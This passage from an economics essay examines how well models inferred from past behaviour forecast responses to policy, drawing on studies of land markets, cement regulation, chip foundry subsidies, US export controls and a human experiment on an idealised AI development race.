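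A change in how conditions develop can reverse the sign of a forecast. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulate a retail industry in which firms need land. The average price of land is 10 in one group of markets and 9 in another, and the firms are otherwise identical. Suppose land prices in the more expensive markets start to behave as they do in the cheaper ones. At any given current price, firms now expect lower future prices than they did before. That makes potential entrants more inclined to wait, and existing firms more inclined to sell their land and leave before the price drops.

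A model that sets the resale value to zero reproduces the firms' original behaviour exactly but predicts the opposite response to future land prices. It attributes the influence of land prices to running costs, so it counts cheaper land in future as a reason to enter now. The true entry rate rises from 7.1% to 10.4%, because land is cheaper on average, but the model predicts 15.1%. A forecaster could make the same mistake about a policy that changes the expected price of AI chips, which a lab must buy to enter and could sell if it left.

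Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar reversal in data on American farmland. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. The researchers used land sale prices as a separate measure of what a field was worth to its owner, which let them reject that assumption. The two models agreed on how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions when replanting costs rise, which is roughly what a fertiliser tax would cause.

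This is a substantial reply to the pessimistic theorems, but it is less useful for labs than for farmers. When agents affect one another, the modeller can learn from the record how one agent would respond to given behaviour by the others. To forecast what the whole industry would do, the modeller must still solve for an equilibrium, and there may be more than one, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that a record can be enough to predict how agents would respond to a policy without being enough to tell whether they would be better or worse off.

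### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well, given its payoffs. Computer scientists have studied what happens without that assumption in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and finds behaviour that achieves it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats inverse reinforcement learning and the estimation of structural models as the same inverse problem.

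In one of the first papers on the method, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. At the extreme, any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's priorities. Later work showed that an observer can remove much of the rest by watching the agent choose optimally in enough different environments.

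*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this remedy fails if the agent may be irrational. The paper divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and includes the agent's biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A lab that always releases first may be pursuing speed competently, pursuing caution but always choosing the least cautious option, or following a habit that serves no goal.

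Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A short program can build them directly from the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of someone's aims and biases takes a long one. Reversing all the rewards and having the planner minimise them adds almost nothing to the program's length. An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's goals or rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

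The observer in the theorem knows what the agent would do in every situation, and so could predict it perfectly without understanding its goals. Forecasters know less, because they have seen the agent act in only some situations, but they need only predict its response to a particular policy. They can ignore a strange explanation of its behavior unless it implies a different response to that policy.

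Two labs can make the same choices even though one of them misjudges its risk. The lab described earlier spends 10 on safety because it expects accident losses of 100/s, where s is its spending. Another lab faces losses of 400/s but underestimates them by a factor of four, so it also spends 10. If liability quadruples, both labs spend 20. Their spending would match at every other level of liability too, so their responses to court rulings couldn't reveal which lab is mistaken. But if a government published accurate estimates of the risk, the mistaken lab would double its spending and the other would change nothing. A forecaster can therefore predict how these labs will respond to liability without knowing whether they misjudge the danger, but must know this to predict how they will respond to better information, which safety testing and incident reporting are largely meant to provide.

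### Ranges instead of single answers

When the data and assumptions fit more than one answer, an economist can report all of them. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki derive limits on the possible answers from the assumption that no cost or resale value is negative. Under that assumption alone, the entry cost in the entry example must lie between 4 and 30, and the 25% subsidy is worth between 1 and 7.5 to a new lab. If sales of used equipment put the resale value between 4 and 8, the entry cost lies between 8 and 12, and the subsidy is worth between 2 and 3.

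The forecaster can do the same for the tax on Gan's prize. If the forecaster knows only that the prize is positive, halving it could leave the hurdle anywhere between 4.5% and 8.25%. The top of the range applies if the prize is almost everything the labs have to gain, because half the prize would still be almost everything. If the prize is worth between one and nine times what each lab keeps regardless, the range narrows to between about 5.0% and 6.75%. (These figures again come from applying Gan's formula.) So the forecaster can say that the tax would lower the hurdle, and roughly how far, without choosing a single value for the prize.

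In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues provide a general method for dynamic choice models. They prove that when the outcome of interest is a single number, the values that fit the data and the model's assumptions form an interval, and they show how to compute its ends. When they apply the method to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturers, the interval shrinks as they add assumptions, so a reader can see how much each assumption narrows it.

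Some intervals are too wide to be useful. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026) consider a rule that would make New York bail judges release as many defendants as the most lenient tenth of judges do. Courts assign judges more or less at random, which makes the judges' records comparable. Even so, the records alone don't limit the estimate of how much misconduct the additional releases would lead to. The stricter judges might meet the requirement by releasing defendants whom no judge had ever released, and nobody knows how those people would behave.

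Heckman and Edward Vytlacil's older approach avoids the problem by assuming policy invariance, which here means that all judges rank defendants by risk in the same order and would keep that order under the new rule. Kolesár and colleagues think this is often implausible. They instead assume a limit on how often judges disagree, based on courts where several judges rule on the same case, and this is enough to produce an informative range.

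Their other application concerns prosecutors in Massachusetts, some of whom drop minor cases more readily than others. The data give a single answer about what would happen if the state assigned all minor cases to the most lenient prosecutors, and that answer suggests less crime. It would take much stronger assumptions to conclude the same about telling the other prosecutors to drop cases at the same rate as the most lenient ones, because the data do not show which cases they would drop.

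A regulator of labs could face the same choice. It might require every lab to withhold as large a share of its models as the most cautious lab does, but the others could comply by withholding models that were never dangerous. Letting the most cautious lab's reviewers make every release decision would have more predictable results, provided they judged rivals' models by the same standard as their own.

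In games, a forecast may also be a range because there is more than one equilibrium. If a market can support one firm but not two, theory predicts that one will enter but not which. Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, treats the forecast as another unknown, subject to the same kind of restrictions as the payoffs, and solves for them together. The resulting range accounts for uncertainty about both the payoffs and the equilibrium. Such a range would have to include both pacing and racing for Fudenberg and Koh's labs at a hazard where they might do either.

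A range still depends on the remaining assumptions. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) draws attention to one that is easy to miss, the particular distribution that modellers usually assume for the random influences on each choice. This assumption affects the result both when they estimate the payoffs and when they compute behaviour under the new policy.

### How thin the record on labs is

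Liu and Lin calculate how much variation an economist needs in order to learn how rivals affect a firm's payoff. The record shows only how the firm behaves given what its rivals usually do. A firm that would earn a lot with its rival absent and little with it present can look the same as one that doesn't care about the rival at all. To tell them apart, the economist has to observe the firm facing several distinct patterns of rival behaviour. The minimum number is

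(MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up,

where M is the number of market situations and K is the number of independent terms the model uses to describe the rivals' influence.

Suppose there are four market situations and a lab has five rivals, each of which either races or holds back, so the rivals can act in 32 combinations. If each combination may affect the lab differently, K is 32 and the economist needs 43 distinct patterns. If the rivals' effects simply add up, K is 6 and 8 patterns are enough. When the payoffs are unrestricted, the economist must also observe the lab under at least two sets of conditions in which the same actions lead to different futures.

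The patterns must also differ by enough to measure. Racing rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% among rivals formally count as three patterns but reveal almost nothing. According to Liu and Lin, if rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, measuring the separate effect of one rival takes about a hundred times as much data, and measuring an effect that depends on two rivals jointly takes about ten thousand times as much.

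Data on American Airlines and Southwest illustrate the difficulty of inferring goals from observed choices. The data cover 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, but Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so there is little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent. Even the most precisely estimated of Southwest's identified effects on American's payoff had a margin of uncertainty almost six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. Narrowing the margin to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

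There are only a few frontier labs, and each makes a handful of major release decisions a year, so researchers have far fewer than 2,204 observations to work with. They have also seldom been able to see what a lab does when all its rivals slow down. The decisions are also hard to compare. Liu and Lin's method requires the firm's payoffs and patience to be the same in every observation, since otherwise "each measurement would be a separate game". An economist who pools a lab's decisions from 2023 and 2026 therefore assumes that the lab's goals stayed the same, even though its size, its owners and its models' capabilities may have changed.

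Private information adds to the problem, because the standard methods assume that the economist can observe the agent's situation. If a lab releases a model three weeks after finishing it, outsiders may conclude that the lab tolerates a lot of risk, when its own tests had shown little risk. Rules on frontier models are also recent. When a rule takes effect for every lab on the same day, there is no unaffected lab to compare against, and anything else that happened around that date could explain a change in behaviour.

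### Data that would help

Sale prices can provide information that observed choices cannot. Besides farmland prices, economists have used the prices of new and scrapped ships to measure what it costs to enter or leave the shipping business. For labs, the prices of used chips and of whole AI companies could narrow the range of possible resale values. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki warn that sold firms may differ from unsold ones, and that a price partly reflects how well each side bargained.

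Evidence on how much a lead is worth would help to choose between the two versions of Gan's contest. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize if κ is 0.075, and a 75% chance if κ is 0.15. Records of how customers moved when one lab pulled ahead could show which value of κ is closer, but only if past leads resemble the ones that will matter later.

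An event that changes what labs expect without changing their current costs would also help. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's example is an improvement in local schools, which raises the future price of commercial land but does not otherwise affect a shop's running costs. The announcement of a chip factory that will open in three years might be such an event for labs. By comparing labs' decisions before and after the announcement, an economist could learn enough about resale values to predict how labs would respond to other changes in expected chip prices, though not how they would respond to a change in their patience.

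Events that halt one lab for reasons unrelated to the others, such as a fire at a data centre or an adverse court ruling, would supply some of the missing variation in rivals' behaviour. Regulators could also create data by asking reviewers from several labs to judge the same set of models and recording which ones each would release. This would measure disagreement between labs, much as the votes of a panel hearing the same case measure disagreement between judges.

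A forecaster would need to know what a lab believed when it acted to tell its goals from its mistakes. A lab could record its estimate of the risk before each release and file it with an auditor. If the lab put the chance of a serious accident at 5% and released the model anyway, a forecaster would learn far more about its priorities than from the release alone. But labs that know a regulator will draw conclusions from these estimates have a reason to write down lower ones.

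## What firm data show about responses to policy

Economists have much better records of cement plants and chip factories than of AI labs, and they have used those records to estimate how firms respond to environmental rules, subsidies and export controls. Some of these studies estimate a full structural model, while others only measure how behaviour changed after a policy, without assuming what the firms want.

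### Recovering costs from the behaviour of cement makers

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, required cement plants to have operating permits. Anyone building a new plant also had to pay for extra environmental reports and tests, which industry sources said cost $5 million to $10 million. Regulators usually estimate the cost of such a rule by adding up what plants will spend to comply. This sum leaves out the effect on competition, which Ryan (2012) set out to measure in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*. If a rule discourages new plants, the existing ones face less competition and can charge more.

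Firms in Ryan's model maximise expected profit and value profit 10% less for each year it is delayed. Each year a firm chooses how much to produce, whether to change its capacity and whether to leave the market, and an outsider may enter. All firms know one another's capacity, but each firm knows only its own cost of building or closing in a given year.

Ryan estimated the model in two steps. In the first, Ryan used records covering about 1980 to 1999 to fit equations for how buyers respond to price, how often firms enter or leave given their rivals' capacity, and how firms adjust their own capacity. Most firms keep their capacity unchanged for years and then change it in one large step. These reduced-form equations describe behavior without explaining it, so on their own they are open to Lucas's critique.

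The second step looks for the costs that would make this behaviour the most profitable choice. Suppose a firm builds a kiln that it expects to bring in $60 million and turns down one that would bring in $40 million. If the firm maximises profit, a kiln must cost between $40 million and $60 million. Ryan applied this reasoning by simulating 1,250 altered versions of the firms' decision rules and searching for the costs that came closest to making every alteration unprofitable. Ryan estimated entry costs last, using the model's value of being in a market to find the costs at which firms would enter as often as they really did.

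Ryan estimated the costs separately for the years before and after 1990. Entry had become much more expensive, while the other costs had not changed. Ryan then solved the model under both sets of costs and found that buyers and producers together had lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. Adding up compliance costs would have missed at least $300 million of this loss. It would also have shown existing firms losing from the rule, when they gained from having fewer competitors. A licence that is expensive mainly for new AI labs could benefit established ones in the same way.

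The result depends on the assumption that cement firms want only profit. If the managers in the kiln example also valued size for its own sake, at $10 million a kiln, the true cost would lie between $50 million and $70 million. If firms had become more cautious in 1990 for reasons unrelated to the law, their caution would have appeared in the model as a higher cost of entry. The profit assumption is fairly safe for a cement company, but less so for a lab whose founders say they are trying to make AI safe or to reach AGI first.

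Ryan also had hindsight, because the study uses behaviour from after 1990 to estimate how the law changed costs. It therefore does not test whether an economist could have forecast the effect in 1989. That economist would have had to put the industry's figure of $5 million to $10 million into a model estimated on earlier data and assume that nothing else would change.

### Why cement was a good case

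Cement is heavy and cheap, so few firms ship it far. In Ryan's data, transport costs about $6 a ton within 50 miles and $26 beyond 500, while cement itself sells for around $67. The country therefore divides into 27 regional markets, half of them with four plants or fewer, and economists can observe roughly the same game in many places over almost two decades. The product hardly varies between firms, and capacity and location alone explain over 99% of the variation in firms' output.

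Regulators took 12 years to settle the new emission limits, so the amendments made it more expensive to build a plant without directly changing the cost of running one. This also made it easier for Ryan to isolate the effect on entry.

Even so, Ryan had to assume that firms play the same equilibrium in every region. If they competed hard in some regions and held back in others, an equation fitted to all of them would describe neither group. Ryan also assumed that firms had not expected the new rules and then believed they would last forever. Finally, Ryan set the fixed cost of running a plant to zero, because estimating it would have required data on firms that stopped production, and none did.

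Ryan used outside information to settle some of the remaining choices. Six versions of the demand equation gave estimates ranging from about 0.1% to 3.2% for the fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. Ryan chose a version that gave 3%, partly because weaker responses implied that a modern plant costs several billion dollars, which contradicted published accounts of plant costs. That version also gave firms an average profit margin of 39%, not far from the 33% that a large cement maker reported in 2002–2004.

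Data on frontier labs have few of these advantages. The labs sell to much of the world at once, so researchers have one market history to study instead of 27, and the labs' products change within months. A rule on frontier models might also raise the costs of entering the market, training models and selling them at the same time.

### Estimating a race between chip foundries

Chip foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, are closer to AI labs because a handful of firms compete in a single world market and each tries to reach the next generation of technology first. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, estimated a model of this race with the five firms that together have held almost the whole market for advanced foundry chips since 2010: TSMC and UMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea, GlobalFoundries of the United States and SMIC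 of China.

Firms in the model advance one generation of technology at a time, as they did in more than 90% of the upgrades in Miao's data since 2003. In each quarter, at most one firm, chosen at random, can invest in research. If it puts in effort d, it succeeds with probability d/(1 + d), so an effort of 1 gives a 50% chance of an upgrade and an effort of 3 gives 75%. A firm behind the leader pays less for the same effort because it can learn from the leader.

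Every firm then decides how much capacity to install in the United States, mainland China and the rest of the world. It learns only afterwards whether trade has been disrupted, for instance by a trade war or a pandemic. It can ship chips anywhere if trade flows freely, but otherwise it can sell only where it has factories.

In Miao's model, firms maximise the expected present value of their profits and plan as far ahead as 2059. Miao allows only one firm to invest at a time, which avoids multiple equilibria. Real foundries all do research at once, so the model's single forecast is partly a result of this rule.

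Miao combined quarterly data on firms' prices, sales and capacity with records of individual factories, and took some costs from industry reports. Miao then estimated the cost of research by finding the values that made the timing of firms' upgrades between 2010 and 2023 most probable. By this estimate, a follower pays 22% of what the leader pays for the same effort. But the data cover only five firms over 56 quarters, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 92%. Followers could therefore be learning almost everything from the leader or almost nothing.

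The model fits well in other respects. Averaged over 10,000 simulated histories, its most advanced technology improves at close to the actual rate, although somewhat too fast at first. The model also implies that firms spend 23.5% of their profit on research. The actual share, which Miao did not use in the estimation, is 18.5% or 27.8%, depending on which expenses count.

### The best subsidy and the government's goal

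Miao's model represents governments through settings, such as a subsidy rate, rather than as players. Miao changes these settings and solves for what firms do, then looks for the American subsidy that most benefits American consumers, net of its cost to the government. This calculation leaves out foundry profits because the leading foundries are foreign.

| | Risk of disruption | Best subsidy | Gain for the US |
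|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, technology fixed | 20% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| One firm, technology fixed | 20% | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| Firms can improve their technology | 20% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Firms can improve their technology | 35% | 25% | 6% |

A higher risk of trade breaking down justifies a larger subsidy, because in a breakdown American consumers would get all the chips made by a factory in Arizona. When trade is open, the factory lowers prices everywhere, though only American taxpayers subsidize it.

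At a risk of 35%, the best rate equals the 25% tax credit in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises domestic chip production. Congress did not necessarily think the risk was 35%, because a government that put it at 20% and also cared about factory jobs or technological leadership could choose 25% too. If a lasting peace over Taiwan were reached, a government concerned only with the risk would have no reason to exceed the low rate that suits an open market, while one that also cared about jobs or leadership still would.

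Miao also takes the risk of disruption from outside the foundry data, using a baseline of 20% drawn from research on economic disasters and geopolitical tension. The model assumes that firms saw no such risk in the years used for estimation. This is plausible, since TSMC described the location of its factories as a minor matter as late as 2010. But if so, the data contain no example of a foundry responding to the risk, and the predicted response comes entirely from the assumption that foundries maximise expected profit. This situation is close to random taxation, a case where Heckman thought old data could not help.

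Miao also considers the CHIPS Act's guardrails, which bar firms that take the subsidy from expanding in China. In the model, the guardrails raise SMIC's research costs because it learns less from its rivals. But if trade breaks down, foreign firms without factories in China cannot sell there, which leaves the market to SMIC and makes better technology more valuable to it. When the risk of such a disruption is 20%, the guardrails make SMIC's next upgrade worth 113% more. The guardrails therefore discourage SMIC's research only if they multiply its research costs by more than 2.13.

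Miao does not estimate how far the guardrails raise those costs, and the possible increase depends heavily on how much SMIC saves through learning, which is uncertain. If SMIC pays 22% of the leader's cost, ending all learning would multiply its costs by about 4.5. If it already pays 92%, its costs could rise by only 9%, and the guardrails could hardly discourage it.

### Whether controls cut the supply

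Studies of export controls mostly avoid such assumptions by comparing firms or products that a control affected with similar ones that it did not. Liu and colleagues use a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review. The study could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the dropped categories.

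The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to those of the comparison firms. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost US supply.

The more recent controls on chips had a smaller direct effect. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly trade figures for 32 products rather than data on firms, and compares targeted with untargeted products, China with other destinations, and the months before the controls with the months after. For example, if exports of a targeted chip fell by 30% to China and 5% elsewhere, the gap would be 25 percentage points. If exports of an untargeted product fell by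 10% to China and 6% elsewhere, the gap would be 4 points, and the method would attribute the difference between the two gaps, a fall of 21 points, to the control.

American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, depending on the estimation method, with weaker evidence for the lower figure. Other countries' chip exports to China showed no clear change in value. Long's simulation assumes that foreign firms would replace every lost American sale. These results count against that assumption, although Long was simulating a complete break in trade.

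American exports of chipmaking machines to China did not change detectably, but exports from the other countries rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese firms were turning to suppliers that the American rules did not yet cover, and buying early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to impose controls. Lucas described similar early buying by firms that purchase equipment before a tax credit lapses. The increase therefore partly reflects a belief that supplies would soon end, and it would be a poor forecast of how China would respond if all the main suppliers imposed controls on the same day.

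Changes in exports also varied widely around the average. The European Union's machine exports to China rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while those of Taiwan, whose chip industry has close ties to American firms, fell by 38%. A forecaster who applied the average to any one of these governments or its firms would have been wrong, and for Taiwan would have predicted a rise instead of a fall.

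### What controls cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the cost of export controls to American firms. The United States keeps lists of foreign organisations to which its firms may not sell certain goods without a licence. Crosignani and colleagues took 732 Chinese organisations from these lists and used data on supply relationships to find their American suppliers. They then compared those suppliers with unaffected American firms of similar size in the same industry.

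When a Chinese customer was added to a list, its American suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than expected from the market's movements. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. Suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, but capital spending did not fall significantly. The $130 billion is not comparable with ITIF's $77 billion, because a share price reflects expected profits over many years and the ITIF figure is one year's sales.

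The suppliers cut ties with the listed customers, as the government intended. They also dropped other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those firms would resell the goods to listed ones. A forecaster who modelled only what the rule prohibited would have underestimated its effect on trade.

Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find new customers in the United States or in friendly countries. In the ban-or-sell example, a ban costs the exporter much less if it can sell the withheld chips to someone else. The assumption that lost sales are not replaced looks about right for these firms, but it may be wrong for makers of AI chips today, because most of the period studied came before the surge in demand for AI chips.

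The listed Chinese firms did better at finding replacements. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and revenues rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States.

### When the rival does more research

Some models of export controls, including Long's simulation and the simplest version of the ban-or-sell example, hold the rival's innovation fixed. Liu and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. Compared with firms that had imported the dropped products, the affected Chinese firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% of the earlier average. The number of inventors on their applications rose by 30.4%. The response began quickly and grew over time.

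The affected firms' patent applications rose by 65.1% in technologies related to the controlled goods and by 41.6% in other fields, so the firms were not simply trying to copy what they could no longer buy. Among Chinese firms that made the controlled goods, related applications rose by 361%, while other applications did not change significantly. The 361% increase was from a very low base, from roughly one related application a year for every 50 of these firms to about one for every 11. The rise in patenting fits Miao's model, in which the guardrails can encourage SMIC's research.

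The size of these effects is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patenting remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also identified the suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of those relationships may have formed because of it. In addition, military usefulness was officials' main criterion for dropping the 18 products. If Beijing began promoting military technology at about the same time, affected firms might have done more research even without the rule. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2007, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a programme that started that year.

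The comparison could also understate the response. Importers of the dropped products had just seen their goods on a draft list, so some may have started research in case those goods were listed later. Any such research would raise the baseline against which the study measures the affected firms.

A modeller who wanted to use these figures would still have to estimate how additional research affects the number of chips the rival can replace. Suppose that w is 15 in the ban-or-sell example. A ban is then worthwhile as long as d, the share of withheld chips that the rival replaces, is below a third. If d started at 0.2 and grew in proportion to the affected firms' research spending, it would rise to 0.30 and the ban would still be worthwhile, but if it grew in proportion to the suppliers' related patents, it would rise to 0.92 and the ban would be a clear mistake. The study doesn't show which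 assumption is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

### More research does not mean the control failed

Liu and colleagues call the increase in innovation an unintended consequence of the rule, but they do not conclude that it made the rule a failure. They leave open whether the research led to lasting gains in productivity. In the years they studied, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms. A firm that spends more on research because it has lost a good supplier may only be trying to return to its earlier position.

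Suppose that China's capability in some technology would have been 100 without a control. The control cuts it to 60, and the research it provokes restores 15 in the first year. Capability is now 75, so the control is still holding it down by 25, even though research is at a record high. If research keeps restoring 15 a year, capability will be back to 100 before the end of the third year, and after that China may move ahead of where it would have been.

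Patent counts can't settle whether such a control failed, because that also depends on what the American government wanted from it. If the government needed a two-year lead, the control succeeded. If it wanted to keep China permanently behind, the control failed. If it wanted China to keep depending on American suppliers, the control worked against that aim from the first day.

### What an average effect leaves out

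Researchers can also learn little about firms' objectives from a measured effect. Suppose two Chinese chipmakers each raise their research spending by half after a US export control, one because customers who used to buy American chips now want Chinese ones, and the other because a ministry pays it to develop a substitute. A study would record the same effect for both. But if the United States lifted the control, the first firm would have reason to cut back its research, while the second would continue for as long as the ministry paid.

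Liu and colleagues found that private firms accounted for most of the response, which fits the commercial explanation somewhat better. However, private firms can also receive state support, and the sample included too few state-owned firms for a reliable comparison. Records of which firms received subsidies, and when, would be more informative.

The American government's objective is just as hard to infer. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* uses a quantitative model of technology licensing between countries and, like the simpler trade models, finds no reason for a government that cares only about consumption to impose export controls unilaterally. The American controls therefore suggest that the government also cares about security, but they don't show how much. The $130 billion in lost market value puts a minimum on how much the government valued the result only if officials foresaw the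 loss and counted all of it when they chose to impose the controls. If they expected American suppliers to find new customers within a year or two, the controls may reflect a modest concern about China and a mistaken forecast about American firms.

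## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Researchers who study real firms have to infer both what each choice was worth and what the firm wanted. An experiment removes part of this problem because the researcher sets the payoff of each choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a race for money and tested whether they responded to the race's risks as expected.

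### An online race between two companies

The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, without knowing the other's choice for that round. The payoffs per round came from Han and colleagues' early race model. Unsafe always gave the higher payoff and moved the company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it ran for nine rounds on average and nobody could plan for the last one.

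The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A round paid only 0.6 to 2.4 units. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds ran a 40% risk.

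Players who never changed their choice could expect these totals:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria.

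Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main hypotheses. They expected participants to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected participants' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. They added the 10% condition later, after behaviour in the other two differed from their model's predictions.

### How people responded to risk

Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The round-by-round analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

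The registered comparison between 60% and 90% therefore found no detectable difference. But the reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 5 or 6 points in either direction.

The higher rate at 10% is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but that comparison treats paired participants as independent, although each could see and react to what the other did. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, which the researchers began recruiting after the other two, and 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that accounted for pairing, nationality and other characteristics, the gap was no longer significant.

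To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict how often a participant chose Unsafe.

### Rivals and race position

When the data supported neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence than tests of registered hypotheses, because a researcher who tries many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

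The clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In a simple version of the regression, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this would raise the rate to about 70%.

Some of this pattern may not be a reaction to the rival. If both people in a pair like Unsafe, Unsafe will often follow Unsafe even if neither pays attention to the other. The preregistered regression allows some pairs to take more risks than others throughout. In that regression, for a participant whose own last move was Safe, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe are 1.3 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe as after the rival plays Safe, compared with 1.9 times in the equivalent exploratory regression. The smaller estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for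 significance (p = 0.057).

The paper's title gives race position a larger role than the data support. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each step by which a player leads:

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

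After a Safe move, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead. After an Unsafe move, players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The 26% figure is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's opening move.

Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because choosing Unsafe helps a player get ahead. Forecasters should therefore not conclude from this experiment that a lab will cut corners whenever it falls behind, or that it will become careful once it leads.

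### A model fitted after the fact

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players imitate successful strategies. It has four strategies:

- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

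A Conditionally Safe player can lose on purpose by copying an Unsafe rival. It stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it never risks a setback, and it earns 16.6 units on average. That is more than the 6.8 units from always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 90%, but less than the 27.2 units from doing so when the maximum risk is 60%.

If players almost always copy whoever earns more, the model predicts a sudden change in the rate of Unsafe play between the 60% and 90% risk levels. A reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives predicted rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, but real participants behaved very differently.

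The model fits best when success has little influence on whom players copy and there is a lot of noise. Players then have only a 52% chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more, compared with 73% in most of Han and colleagues' early examples, and they switch strategy at random one time in twenty. With these settings, the model reproduces the general pattern of more Unsafe play at 10% and little difference between 60% and 90%.

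This is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people played and then adjusted the settings to match the median rates of Unsafe play in the three conditions. There was also little to explain, since a population that ignored money, with all four strategies equally common, would choose Unsafe exactly half the time, which is not far from what people did.

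The model did make one prediction in advance. The researchers added the 10% condition because an updated version implied that behaviour would differ more at low risk, and the difference went in the expected direction. But almost any model in which people take more risks when the risks are smaller would have predicted this, and the 10% group contained a different mix of people. A harder test would be to keep the strategies and settings fixed and forecast play under a new rule, such as a fine for each Unsafe round, before anyone plays under it.

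Such a forecast would also depend on why success had so little influence. In the model, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the influence of success, so the fit cannot show whether participants cared little about £2 or had trouble seeing which strategy earned more. Larger prizes might change behaviour considerably if the stakes were too low, but would change it less if people were confused.

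### Known payoffs and unknown goals

Fernández Domingos and Han knew every payment in the game, but participants still didn't respond to risk as the two had forecast. Forecasters of real labs have a harder task because they also have to estimate the payoffs. The result does not show that the participants were indifferent to money.

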